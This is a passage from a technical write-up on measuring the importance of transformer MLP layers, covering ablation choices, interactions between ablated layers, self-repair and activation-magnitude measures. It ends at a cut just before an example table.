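The effect of a swap depends heavily on which prompt the replacement output comes from. Guo and colleagues sorted their prompt pairs by subject (such as a person or company) and relation (such as "is a citizen of"). Swapping the first MLP's output gave an index of 0.214 when both differed, 0.081 when only the relation was the same, and 0.172 when only the subject was the same. So this MLP seems to respond more to the kind of question than to the subject. The attention in layer 9 showed the reverse pattern, and its index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject stayed the same.

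The values 0.214, 0.172 and 0.081 each measure the first MLP's importance for a different distinction, so no single one is its true importance. With mean ablation, the distinction depends on which texts are averaged, because they determine what counts as constant. The choice of ablation therefore helps define the task. For example, an MLP can be essential for recognizing that a question is about ownership but unimportant for telling one company from another.

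In a test of depth zones on general text, swapping MLP outputs between unrelated documents removes more information than swapping them between documents that share a language or topic. If early MLPs mostly identify the language and later ones the topic, a sample of only English news would make the early zone look less important under either mean ablation or resampling. Zeroing would still remove what the English texts have in common, so its measured effect would include that loss as well as any harm from the zero itself.

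Some interventions corrupt a component without replacing its output with a fixed value. Salfati rounded the weights of GPT-2's attention and MLP layers to 2 bits, which leaves four levels. The KL divergence was 1.1 for the MLP in block 0, between 0.3 and 2.1 for those in blocks 2–4, between 0.09 and 0.29 in blocks 5–9, and 0.18 in block 11. Rounding the attention weights did much more harm in block 0 (4.7) and block 11 (0.80). The low values for MLPs in the middle blocks fit the pattern from whole-layer deletion. But coarse rounding damages some weights less than others, so a low divergence may mean either that the model hardly needs the MLP or that the rounded MLP still works.

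### Replacing an MLP with a linear map

All the constants above remove everything the MLP computes. A linear replacement keeps part of it. With v for the MLP's normalized input, the experimenter records pairs of v and m in the intact model and fits

```
m ≈ A·v + b
```

by regression. Mean ablation is the special case in which A is zero and b is μ. If the model does almost as well with the fitted map, the MLP may be important, but its nonlinearity isn't. The remaining damage estimates what the hidden neurons add beyond a simple matrix multiplication.

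Salfati tested a broader replacement in the last block of Mistral 7B, using one linear map from the block's input in place of both attention and the MLP. The map has 6.3 million parameters instead of 218 million, and it raised perplexity on new text by only 1.71, compared with 3.05 for skipping the MLP alone. So removing the last MLP outright hurts the model, but a much simpler function of the same input can make up for a good part of the loss.

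Salfati also reports how well the linear maps fit, using R², the share of a block's squared output that the map reproduces. In Mistral, R² rises from 0.17 in the first block to 0.45, 0.58 and 0.64 in blocks 5, 15 and 25, and to 0.93 in the last. In GPT-2 it is about 0.95 throughout. Salfati infers that Mistral's early blocks build features nonlinearly and its late blocks refine them almost linearly.

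The scores for Mistral are weaker evidence than the perplexity result. Salfati fitted the maps on 8,192 tokens, and Mistral's input has 4,096 coordinates. Without a penalty on large weights, such a fit would explain about half the variance of pure noise on the tokens used for fitting. Salfati did use a penalty, which reduces this effect by an amount that is hard to judge, so the middle scores may be poor evidence about the blocks themselves. The corresponding figure for GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, is about 9%, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable either.

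A few enormous outputs can also dominate R². In the 256-token example, the first token accounts for more than 99.9% of the total squared output, so a map could score almost 1 by getting that token right and every other token wrong. Reporting R² without first tokens would show whether this happened in Mistral. Perplexity is less affected because every predicted token counts toward it.

A test of the MLP alone would leave attention running and fit a linear map from v to m in one layer at a time. How to interpret the result depends heavily on whether the experimenter retrains the model afterward. If all other weights stay fixed, the damage shows how much the trained model relies on the MLP's nonlinearity. If the experimenter fine-tunes the rest of the model around the linear map, other layers can learn to compensate, and the extra training on the test domain may lower the loss on its own. A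 low loss after fine-tuning would show that a model can do without the nonlinearity in that layer, even if the original model depended on it. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the replacement, the experimenter would have to fine-tune an unaltered copy on the same text and compare the two.

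## Removing several layers at once

As Lee's results for layers 19–21 showed, a zone's damage need not equal the sum of its single-layer damages. The difference comes from interactions between layers. For two layers, A and B, the interaction is the joint damage minus the two separate damages:

```
I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B)
```

A positive interaction means that removing both layers does more damage than expected from removing each one separately, and a negative interaction means that it does less.

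### Redundancy and overlap

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is", and two MLPs determine the lead, in logits, of "Paris" over its only serious alternative. If the MLPs are redundant, either one can add 6 to the lead on its own. If they overlap, one identifies the country and the other converts it into the name of its capital, so the lead is 6 only when both run.

| | Lead, intact | Lead, one zeroed | Lead, both zeroed | Damage, one | Damage, both | Interaction |
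|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.693 | +0.69 |
| Overlap | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.691 | 0.691 | −0.69 |

Damage here means the rise in loss. When two MLPs are redundant, meaning either can do the job alone, zeroing one layer at a time makes both look dispensable, even though the model performs at chance with both removed. When two MLPs overlap because both are needed for the same prediction, adding their separate damages counts the loss of that prediction twice.

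The redundancy in this example depends on the measure. In logits, each MLP contributes 6 to the lead and the pair contributes 12, so the interaction is zero. Removing one MLP barely changes the loss because a lead of 6 gives almost as low a loss as a lead of 12. The interaction can also differ between loss and perplexity. If zeroing either of two MLPs doubles perplexity from 10 to 20, and zeroing both raises it to 40, their effects on loss add up exactly, but perplexity rises by 30 points, which is more than the sum of the separate increases, 20.

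In real models, removing several components together can do more or less damage than the sum of their individual effects. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads copy the right name into the prediction on indirect-object identification. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. On the same task, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) replaced head outputs with those from a prompt containing other names. Replacing the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the lead by about 4.7, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so replacing the other 118 undid some of the damage.

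Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for a rule that predicts the sign of the interaction. He zeroed two components in different layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, separately and together, for five pairs of names. Three pairs gave a measurable interaction. The sign of the summed damages predicted two of them correctly but failed for Sarah and Tom, where each removal did damage on its own but the interaction was −0.117. Khemais's analysis suggests that a simple rule is unlikely to work because the interaction depends on two quantities that the separate damages don't measure: how much of the earlier component's contribution reaches the later one, and how sensitive the later one is to that particular change.

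### Three layers or more

For three layers, inclusion and exclusion removes everything that single layers and pairs already explain:

```
I(A,B,C) = D(A,B,C)
           − D(A,B) − D(A,C) − D(B,C)
           + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)
```

If the Paris example had a third redundant MLP, removing any one of the three would cause almost no damage, removing any two would cause 0.002, and removing all three would cause 0.693. The three-way interaction would be about +0.69 and each pair's interaction only about 0.002, so testing every pair would miss the redundancy.

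The damage from removing three layers together is the sum of the damages from removing each one alone, the pair interactions and the three-way interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves the corresponding result for sets of any size. Computing every term for an eight-layer zone takes 255 ablations, one for each nonempty subset of its layers.

In Lee's test of layers 19–21 at image tokens, ablating all three layers together produced a change of +0.044, while the changes from ablating each layer alone sum to −0.057. The difference of +0.101 is the total effect of interactions between the layers. That total can't be divided into pairwise and three-way interactions without also ablating each of the three pairs.

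Gong and colleagues offer a cheaper test for one component u and a set S:

```
[D(S and u) − D(S)] − D(u)
```

Removing layer u after the layers in S are gone can do more or less damage than removing u alone. The difference is the sum of all the interactions that link u to members of S. In a zone test, this difference would show whether a layer that seems dispensable becomes important once its neighbors are missing.

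### How later layers compensate

Later layers can also make up for some of what a removed layer contributed, which researchers call compensation or self-repair. Suppose an MLP adds 2.0 to the right token's logit through the direct path. After the experimenter zeroes it, later layers contribute 1.4 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The damage from removing a single layer can therefore understate what that layer normally does.

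McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player plays. At the last token, they replaced one attention or MLP layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts, then measured how every later layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit changed. For most layers, this ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it.

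Ablating an important attention layer typically caused one later attention layer to increase its contribution, while most others barely changed. Late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. At middle depths, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation for attention layers was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes and came almost entirely from MLPs. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout.

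The two responses have different implications for importance, but an ablation score alone can't distinguish them. *The Hydra Effect* separates them with a toy model, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives a numerical example of erasure. In that example, one component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, which accurately measures the component's net contribution. If a backup takes over instead, the damage is small even though the model still needs the function that the removed component performed.

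*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the experiments to single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Ablating a head that directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit might lower that logit by only 0.2, and the difference of 0.3 is counted as self-repair. The effect appeared across model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes raised the right token's logit.

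Rescaling by the final normalization restored roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though the paper presents this figure as a rough indication. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M shortened the residual stream on every selected token, while resample ablation shortened it on 91% of them. A few neurons in the last MLP also supplied much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron restored at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined.

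However, removing a single component can do little damage even when the others don't compensate for it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that redundancy can be enough. Suppose a decision depends only on the sign of a sum, and two components each contribute +3 on one input and −1 on another. Removing either component leaves both decisions unchanged, but copying either one's value from the first input to the second changes the second sum from −2 to +2, which flips the decision.

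### Later evidence on compensation

Newer work supports the observation that components matter more after others are removed, but questions whether the model is reacting to the removal. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads by how much their ablation effects grew once the three name-copying heads were removed. Documented backup heads ranked above other heads 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

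Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure from 94% to 40%, so the response depends on which heads are missing rather than on how badly the model is disrupted. Gong and colleagues also removed the three name-copying heads while holding the selected backup heads at their original outputs, and the correct name's lead fell sharply. The backup heads therefore contribute to the repair.

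*Every Ablation Is a Dose* explains such changes without a backup that switches on. In four models judging whether statements are true, one or two neurons carried just over half of the evidence for the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, the experimenters reduced it gradually and then reversed it. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 its normal value and 0 neutral, then a later component's contribution was close to a straight line:

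```
contribution = own + γλ
```

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −1. In the intact model, the two parts cancel and the component appears dormant. When the signal falls to neutral, the component contributes 1, as a newly activated backup would, but it follows the same rule in both cases. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the values at two other strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

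This is good evidence against a simple on-off switch in that task, though the experiment covers only one kind of question and one answer position. Normalization also accounted for much less of the response, at most 4.5% in the cases checked. That doesn't directly contradict the earlier 30%, because deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing a signal with its opposite may not.

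Most of these results concern attention heads, attention layers or individual neurons, so they don't give a correction factor for an MLP zone. But they suggest that zeroing a whole zone may do more damage than the sum of the damage from zeroing each of its layers alone, because it also removes the later MLPs that could have compensated for the loss of an earlier one.

### Computation that needs several layers

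Interactions can also reveal computation that no layer performs alone. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure this in the residual stream rather than in the loss. Let h be the stream entering a group of layers, g the vector a layer adds, and F(S) the stream after running only the layers in S. For layers i and j, the joint part is

```
U(i,j) = F(i,j) − F(i) − F(j) + h
       = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)
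```

The second line is the change in layer j's output caused by running layer i first. It is zero if layer j's output is the same with or without layer i. For larger groups, Kim and Lim use inclusion-exclusion to subtract the effects of all smaller groups. They divide the length of the result by the length of the last layer's actual output. "Layer" here includes both attention and MLP, so the results don't isolate MLPs.

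They tested five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B on Wikipedia text, in windows of two to six adjacent layers. The scores for two of the models show the range:

| Model and checkpoint | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, untrained | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-6.9B, last checkpoint | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
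| Amber-7B, first checkpoint | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Amber-7B, last checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Early in training, the joint part shrinks quickly as the group gets larger. By the last checkpoint it no longer does, and every model has a higher score at every group size. There is no fixed number of layers that must act together. Kim and Lim stopped at six because the number of runs doubles with each added layer.

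These scores aren't shares of a layer's output. The six-layer score adds and subtracts 32 versions of the last layer's output. If those versions were unrelated vectors of equal length, the score would be about 5.7. A score of 1.40 could therefore partly reflect erratic behavior on streams that never occur in training, rather than a useful six-layer computation.

To test whether the joint part affects predictions, they subtracted it from the stream after the last layer in the group. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Removing the joint part did more damage than removing the random vector in all 35 combinations of model and group size. For three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. For four layers in Amber-7B, the factors were 1.1 and 1.04. Some of the larger effects may come from massive activations,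 because subtracting one could disrupt attention sinks, which subtracting a random vector would not.

Kim and Lim also removed groups of layers. In Pythia-6.9B, removing layers 22–25 raised perplexity from 19.3 to 39.7, while removing layers 3–6 raised it to 8,146. Removing groups with stronger joint computation usually raised perplexity more, but not always, since two layers can interact weakly and still each do something essential. In Pythia-1B, removing layers 1–2, the adjacent pair with the weakest interaction, raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233, while removing layers 13–14, the pair with the strongest, raised it only to 91.

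### Replacing successive blocks with linear maps

Replacing a layer with an approximation is less disruptive than removing it, but approximations interact too. Salfati's linear map for Mistral 7B's last block raised perplexity by only 1.71, but replacing five blocks in succession raised it by 151, and the R² of the fit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 over the sequence. Multiplying 1.71 by five wouldn't give a fair prediction for five successive blocks, because the last block is unusually easy to replace, as no later block uses its output.

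Salfati gives two reasons for the failure. Each map leaves an error in the residual stream, and those errors accumulate. They also change the input to later blocks, where a linear approximation may no longer work.

The accuracy of an approximation can depend on its input. For example, the line 6v − 9 approximates v² well near v = 3. At v = 3.1 it gives 9.60 instead of 9.61, but at v = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. Similarly, replacements that work when tested one block at a time may not work together, so the combined model has to be tested too.

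### Reporting damage from a zone

A zone's total damage should appear alongside the damage from each layer alone and from cumulative removal, which zeroes one more layer at each step. The damage added at each step depends on the order. In the invented 24-layer model, zeroing layer 0 first does 3.40 of damage, and zeroing layers 1–7 then adds 1.10. Zeroing layers 1–7 first does 0.90, and zeroing layer 0 then adds 3.60, for the same total of 4.50.

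Removing the second of the two redundant MLPs causes almost all the damage, whichever one it is, so a cumulative curve in one order would make that MLP look essential and the other useless. Running the curve in both directions shows that this depends on the order of removal. For eight layers, the single-layer sweep and both curves take 21 ablations, far fewer than the 255 needed to measure every interaction.

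One way to divide the total damage among layers is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the damage a layer adds over all possible removal orders. This is equivalent to splitting each interaction equally among the layers involved. It gives each MLP in the Paris example about 0.35, whether the two are redundant or overlapping. But zeroing just one of them does almost no damage if they are redundant and destroys the prediction if they overlap. Someone deciding whether to delete a single layer therefore needs to know the damage from zeroing it alone as well as its share of the total.

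## What activation magnitude measures

The experiments so far change the model and measure the effect on its predictions. Measuring the size of a layer's output takes much less computation. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a pruning study of robot-control models, counts one forward pass for a common activation-based score and L+1 for removing each of L layers in turn. Size would therefore be a convenient substitute for ablation if the two agreed on which layers matter.

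Activation magnitude, importance and role are different properties. In the earlier example, an MLP adds a vector of length 10 when the text is French. Its activation magnitude on a French page is 10, and its role is to signal the language. Its importance also depends on whether another MLP provides the same signal.

### Measures of size

Papers measure a layer's contribution in several ways. Here y is the residual stream before the MLP adds its output m, and z = y + m is the stream after. The vector μ is the average of m over a set of texts.

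```
absolute norm          ‖m‖
relative norm          ‖m‖ / ‖y‖
variance               average of ‖m − μ‖²
change of direction    1 − average of cos(y, z)
```

An MLP's relative norm depends on the choice of denominator. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) divides the length of the MLP's output by the length of y. Another version, called "relative magnitude", divides it by the length of z. If an MLP adds a vector of length 6 pointing directly opposite to a stream of length 8, the resulting stream has length 2. The MLP then scores 6/8 = 0.75 with y as the denominator and 6/2 = 3 with z.

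An MLP that writes the same large vector for every text has zero variance in its output, although later layers may rely on that vector. High variance doesn't guarantee importance either. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) point out that a neuron may track a feature that varies a lot but is irrelevant to the task. They used entropy to measure how much each neuron's output varies in small image classifiers, and they advise against comparing such scores across layers.

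**Change of direction.** Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced the best-known version, Block Influence. It compares the stream x entering a whole block with the stream z leaving it, so it includes attention as well as the MLP:

```
BI = 1 − average of cos(x, z) over tokens
```

The score is 0 if the block leaves the direction of the stream unchanged, and 1 if it turns the stream by 90 degrees. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) uses cosine similarity for pruning because it ignores the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity also limits the influence of outliers. In a chunk of 256 tokens, a massive activation at the first token can dominate an average of norms, but no single token can change the average cosine by more than 2/256.

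"Magnitude" can also mean two other quantities. Pruning papers sometimes use it for the sum of the absolute values of a layer's weights, which *Drop-Then-Recovery* lists as a score that needs no forward pass. Other papers use it for the norm of the residual stream instead of the norm of what a layer adds to it. Men and colleagues note that ranking layers by the stream's norm gives the same order as ranking them by depth.

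### Four measures, four rankings

The measures can give completely different results. In this invented example, the stream entering each MLP is nearly the same for every text. MLPs A and B write along the stream's existing direction, while C and D write at right angles to it. D's output changes sign from text to text.

| MLP | Length of y | Absolute norm | Relative norm | Variance | Change of direction |
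|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | **30** | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | **0.80** | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 | **0.14** |
| D | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | **400** | 0.07 |

Each measure ranks a different MLP first, and the relative norm reverses the order given by the absolute norm. The table doesn't show zeroing which MLP would do the most damage, because it contains no information about the later layers or the right answer.

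### Why size alone can't determine damage

Calculus shows what is missing. Let L(z) be the loss as a function of the stream after the MLP, with all later layers running as usual. Zeroing the MLP changes the stream from z to z − m, so a Taylor expansion gives

```
damage = L(z − m) − L(z)
       = −g·m + ½ mᵀHm − …
```

Here g is the gradient, which contains the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate of z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient itself changes. When an experiment zeroes the MLP at every position, g and m include the coordinates from all positions. To first order,

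```
damage ≈ −g·m = −‖g‖ · ‖m‖ · cos(angle between g and m)
```

Damage therefore depends on the length of m, on how sensitive the rest of the model is to changes at that point, and on whether m points in a direction that lowers the loss. If one MLP's output has length 30, with a gradient of length 0.02 and a cosine of −0.1 between them, the estimated damage is 0.06. If another MLP's output has length 3, with a gradient of length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.9, the estimated damage is 0.54, nine times as much even though the output is shorter.

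Pruning researchers have used this estimate in place of ablation because it takes only one forward and one backward pass to compute for all layers. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) cites work that uses Taylor expansions to estimate the loss from removing a layer.

For a whole MLP, the first-order term should have a small average on text like the training data, even if the MLP is indispensable. Multiplying m by a number close to 1 has the same effect as multiplying W_down and b_down by that number. At a minimum of the training loss, a small change in the weights has no first-order effect, so the average of g·m over the training data must be zero. Real models don't reach an exact minimum, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also shifts the result, so the average may not be exactly zero. But since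 it should be small, most of the average damage must come from the second-order and higher terms.

The second-order term grows with the square of the output's length, but it also depends on direction. If the loss is flat along m, H contributes nothing, however long m is. The expansion is also accurate only for small changes, and zeroing an MLP often isn't a small change. The two redundant MLPs from the Paris example show how badly the expansion can fail. Each adds 6 logits to the right token's lead, for a total of 12.

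| MLPs zeroed | First-order estimate | With second-order term | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.00004 | 0.00015 | 0.0025 |
| Both | 0.00007 | 0.0005 | 0.693 |

With both MLPs running, the model is so confident that the loss curve is almost flat, and neither the first nor the second derivative reflects the steep rise further away. The second-order estimate of how much the loss increases when both are removed is therefore more than 1,000 times too low.

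The problem is worse for a depth zone, because the first-order estimate just adds up the estimates for each layer and leaves out all interactions between them. The second-order term includes interactions between pairs of layers, but not among three or more. Zeroing eight MLPs also moves the residual stream much further than zeroing one, possibly into states where the original gradient is irrelevant.

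### What normalization does to a long output

Later layers receive the residual stream only after normalization. Assuming RMSNorm with equal gains, normalization rescales the stream without changing its direction, so it helps to compare that direction with and without the MLP output. In an invented example, an MLP output of length 3 is at right angles to a stream of length 4. Their sum has length 5, and the cosine of the angle between the sum and the original stream is 4/5. Removing the output therefore turns the stream by about 37 degrees.

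In the other case, the output has length 30 and the final stream has length 100, with a cosine of 0.98 between them. Split the output into a part along z and a part at right angles to it:

```
part along z            30 × 0.98          = 29.4
part at right angles    30 × √(1 − 0.98²)  = 6.0

angle after removal     arctan(6.0 / (100 − 29.4)) ≈ 4.8°
```

| | Short output | Long output |
|---|---|---|
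| Length of m | 3 | 30 |
| Length of y | 4 | 70.9 |
| Length of z | 5 | 100 |
| Relative norm | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Angle between y and z | 36.9° | 4.8° |
| Change-of-direction score | 0.20 | 0.0036 |
| Change in the next layer's normalized input, relative to its length | 63% | 8% |

The long output is ten times the length of the short one but changes the next layer's input much less. The relative norm ranks the two outputs correctly but understates the gap, because it counts the 29.4 that only lengthens the stream. Block Influence exaggerates the gap because 1 − cos is roughly proportional to the square of the angle for small angles, so a turn about 8 times as large scores about 56 times as high.

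*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that in pre-norm models, the stream's scale has little effect on the next block but still affects the gradients computed during training. Normalization divides the stream by its size, so it also divides the gradients flowing back through it by that size. If the final stream were twice as long, m would double in length and g would halve, so the product g·m would stay the same.

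For the last MLP, normalization also removes part of m from the first-order estimate. Stretching the final stream z doesn't change the prediction, so g has no component along z. If the long output came from the last MLP, its component of 29.4 along z would contribute nothing to first order, and only the 6.0 perpendicular to z would count. But removing all of m would still shorten the stream to 70.9. In an earlier layer, that would give later additions about 1.4 times their usual weight.

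A small turn can be important. The 6.0 update might contain the only information about whether a sentence is negated, while the 37-degree turn might affect directions that no later layer uses.

### Residual norms grow with depth

Norms are especially hard to compare between depth zones because the stream in a pre-norm model usually gets longer from layer to layer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If L layers each write an independent vector of length 1, the squared length of the sum is L on average, so the stream has length √L. The next layer would need to write a vector of about that length to be able to overwrite what is there. If it writes another vector of length 1, at right angles to the stream, its effect shrinks with depth:

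| Earlier outputs | Length of stream | Turn from one more output | Change-of-direction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 26.6° | 0.106 |
| 16 | 4 | 14.0° | 0.030 |
| 64 | 8 | 7.1° | 0.008 |

Men and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why deep layers have low Block Influence, but the argument strictly applies only to models with random weights. Training could make later outputs longer as the stream grows. Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay discourages this, because longer outputs need larger weights. According to *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer*, models probably avoid the penalty by increasing the learned gain of the normalization before each block.

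Trained models differ in how closely the growth of their later layers' outputs matches that of the residual stream. Heimersheim and Turner found in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass* (2023) that the stream in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer, becoming almost five times as long between layers 5 and 41. The MLP outputs grow at about the same rate, while the attention outputs grow more slowly than the stream from around layer 30. An MLP output of length 10 at layer 5 is therefore as large, relative to the stream, as one of length 49 at layer 41. Random vectors of a standard size also produced longer outputs when fed into later MLPs, so at least part of the growth comes from the weights.

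Heimersheim and Turner suggest that this growth may be useful. Because a layer receives only the normalized stream, it can't easily write a vector of the right length to cancel an old one exactly, but it can write new information at a larger size. In some of the other models they tested, however, the norm fell in later layers.

Csordás and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream grows rapidly with depth, while the outputs of attention and MLP layers grow more slowly. The norm of these outputs relative to the stream stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. These figures come from only ten math problems. Also around the middle, the cosine between a layer's output and the stream changes from mostly negative to positive. They interpret negative values as erasing features and positive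 values as strengthening them, but acknowledge that a layer that erases and writes at the same time would blur the distinction.

Models with other designs have different norm profiles. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that the stream in standard models can become up to 120 times as long as in models that control its growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several ways to control it, including scaling down the normalized input to later blocks and bounding the size of each update. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that in Peri-LN models the stream's magnitude grows at most linearly with depth and its variance at most quadratically, and that no such limit exists for pre-norm models. The quadratic limit allows for outputs that all point the same way. Kim and colleagues observed steadier growth, which we would expect if the outputs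 pointed in mostly unrelated directions.

Many researchers attribute weak late layers to the growth of the stream. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models with 12 to 32 layers and found that deeper models ended with higher variance. They also measured each layer's Jacobian, the matrix of how its output stream changes with its input stream. In deeper layers this matrix came closer to the identity, which they take as a sign that those layers do little. But a layer that adds the same long vector to every input also has a Jacobian equal to the identity. The Jacobian measures how much small changes in the stream change the added vector, not how long that vector is or whether the prediction depends on it. A longer stream also brings the Jacobian closer to the identity, because normalization divides by the stream's size.

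If the growth of the stream were the main cause, curbing it should make late layers more useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, using a method designed to curb this growth by scaling down the normalized input to deeper layers. These models used their late layers no more than standard models did, and by some measures less. So the growth of the stream probably isn't the whole explanation.

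### How a small early output can matter

As the residual stream grows through the network, an early MLP layer's output makes up a smaller share of it, which weakens the output's direct effect on the prediction. But later layers receive that output as part of their input, so their outputs may depend on it.

Suppose an early MLP writes +0.1 or −0.1 along some direction, depending on whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". The stream has length 10, so the output turns it by only about 0.6 degrees. Ignoring normalization, suppose each of the next six MLPs reads the value in that direction and adds twice as much again:

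| | Early MLP | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of output | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 16.2 | 48.6 |
| Total in that direction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 24.3 | 72.9 |

Zeroing the early MLP reduces the final total from 72.9 to 0, and the model can no longer tell "yes" from "no". Zeroing the last MLP removes an output 486 times as large but leaves a total of 24.3, which has the right sign, so the answer stays the same. The gradient reflects this difference, since changing the early MLP's output by 1 changes the final total by 729, compared with 1 for the last MLP.

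Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the early change is. For any cosine-based score above zero, they construct a transformer that answers every question in a dataset correctly and in which one layer has that score, the lowest in the model. Removing that layer makes every answer wrong. The construction combines later amplification, which they call a snowball effect, with large changes that other layers make in directions that don't affect the answer. A low score therefore can't guarantee that a layer is dispensable. But the proof concerns constructed models, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained ones.

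Csordás and colleagues measured how strongly later layers depend on earlier ones in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one whole layer and recording how much the output of every later layer changed, relative to its normal size. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later outputs much more than skipping one in the second half. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so the typical dependence may be weaker. First-half layers also have larger relative norms, so in this model their strong downstream effects don't come from unusually small outputs. Second-half layers were still about as important as first-half layers for predicting the current token.

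## Evidence that magnitude and importance come apart

The comparison of size and importance in Llama 3.1 70B covers whole layers rather than MLPs alone. A direct test for MLPs would measure the length of each MLP's output in one model, zero each MLP in turn, and compare the output lengths with the effects of zeroing. A brief search found no study that reports both. The available evidence is indirect and comes from whole layers, hidden neurons, directions in the residual stream and attention heads.

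### Norms and damage by depth

Lad and colleagues come closest to a layer-by-layer comparison. They measured MLP output norms in 16 models and deleted layers in eight of them. The norms rise toward the final layers in all 16, while deletion does the most harm at both ends of a model and little in the middle. Norms and damage therefore both rise in the last layers, but the trend in norms doesn't predict the damage from deleting the first layer, which wrecks every model.

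Even the agreement in the last layers may not be due to the MLPs, since deleting a layer also removes its attention. When Salfati rounded GPT-2's weights to 2 bits, rounding the attention in the last layer did over four times as much damage as rounding the MLP there. Rounding the first MLP did six times as much damage as rounding the last one. Zeroing could rank these parts differently, but if it gave the same order, GPT-2's last MLP would account for little of the damage from deleting the last layer, despite its large output.

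The norms are also absolute rather than relative to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, MLP outputs grow at about the same rate as the stream, so larger outputs in later layers don't necessarily mean that those MLPs change the stream more.

A single correlation would be a poor summary of such profiles. Take an invented six-layer model in which norms rise steadily and damage is highest at the two ends:

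| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output norm | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| Damage when zeroed | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The rank correlation between norm and damage is −0.2 over all six layers, 0.4 without layer 0, and 1.0 without layers 0 and 1. Someone who studied only the last four layers would conclude that a larger norm always means more damage.

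### Loss-critical channels

Inside a single MLP there are thousands of units to compare instead of a few dozen layers. Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, scored the channels of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 of them in each layer. A channel is one hidden neuron together with the weights that feed it and the column of the down-projection that it writes. Their score estimates how much the loss would rise if the channel's activation were zero:

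```
s_i  = v_i · g
LP_i = ½ · average of (u_i · s_i)²
```

Here u_i is the channel's activation, v_i is its column, and g is the gradient of the loss at the MLP output, so s_i is the rate at which the loss changes with u_i. The product u_i·s_i is the size of the previous section's first-order estimate, applied to one channel. Squaring it estimates the second-order term, because squared gradients can approximate the curvature of the loss. The score leaves out the first-order term.

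The score depends on whether a channel is active at the tokens where the loss is sensitive to it. Three invented channels, each seen at two tokens, show the difference this makes:

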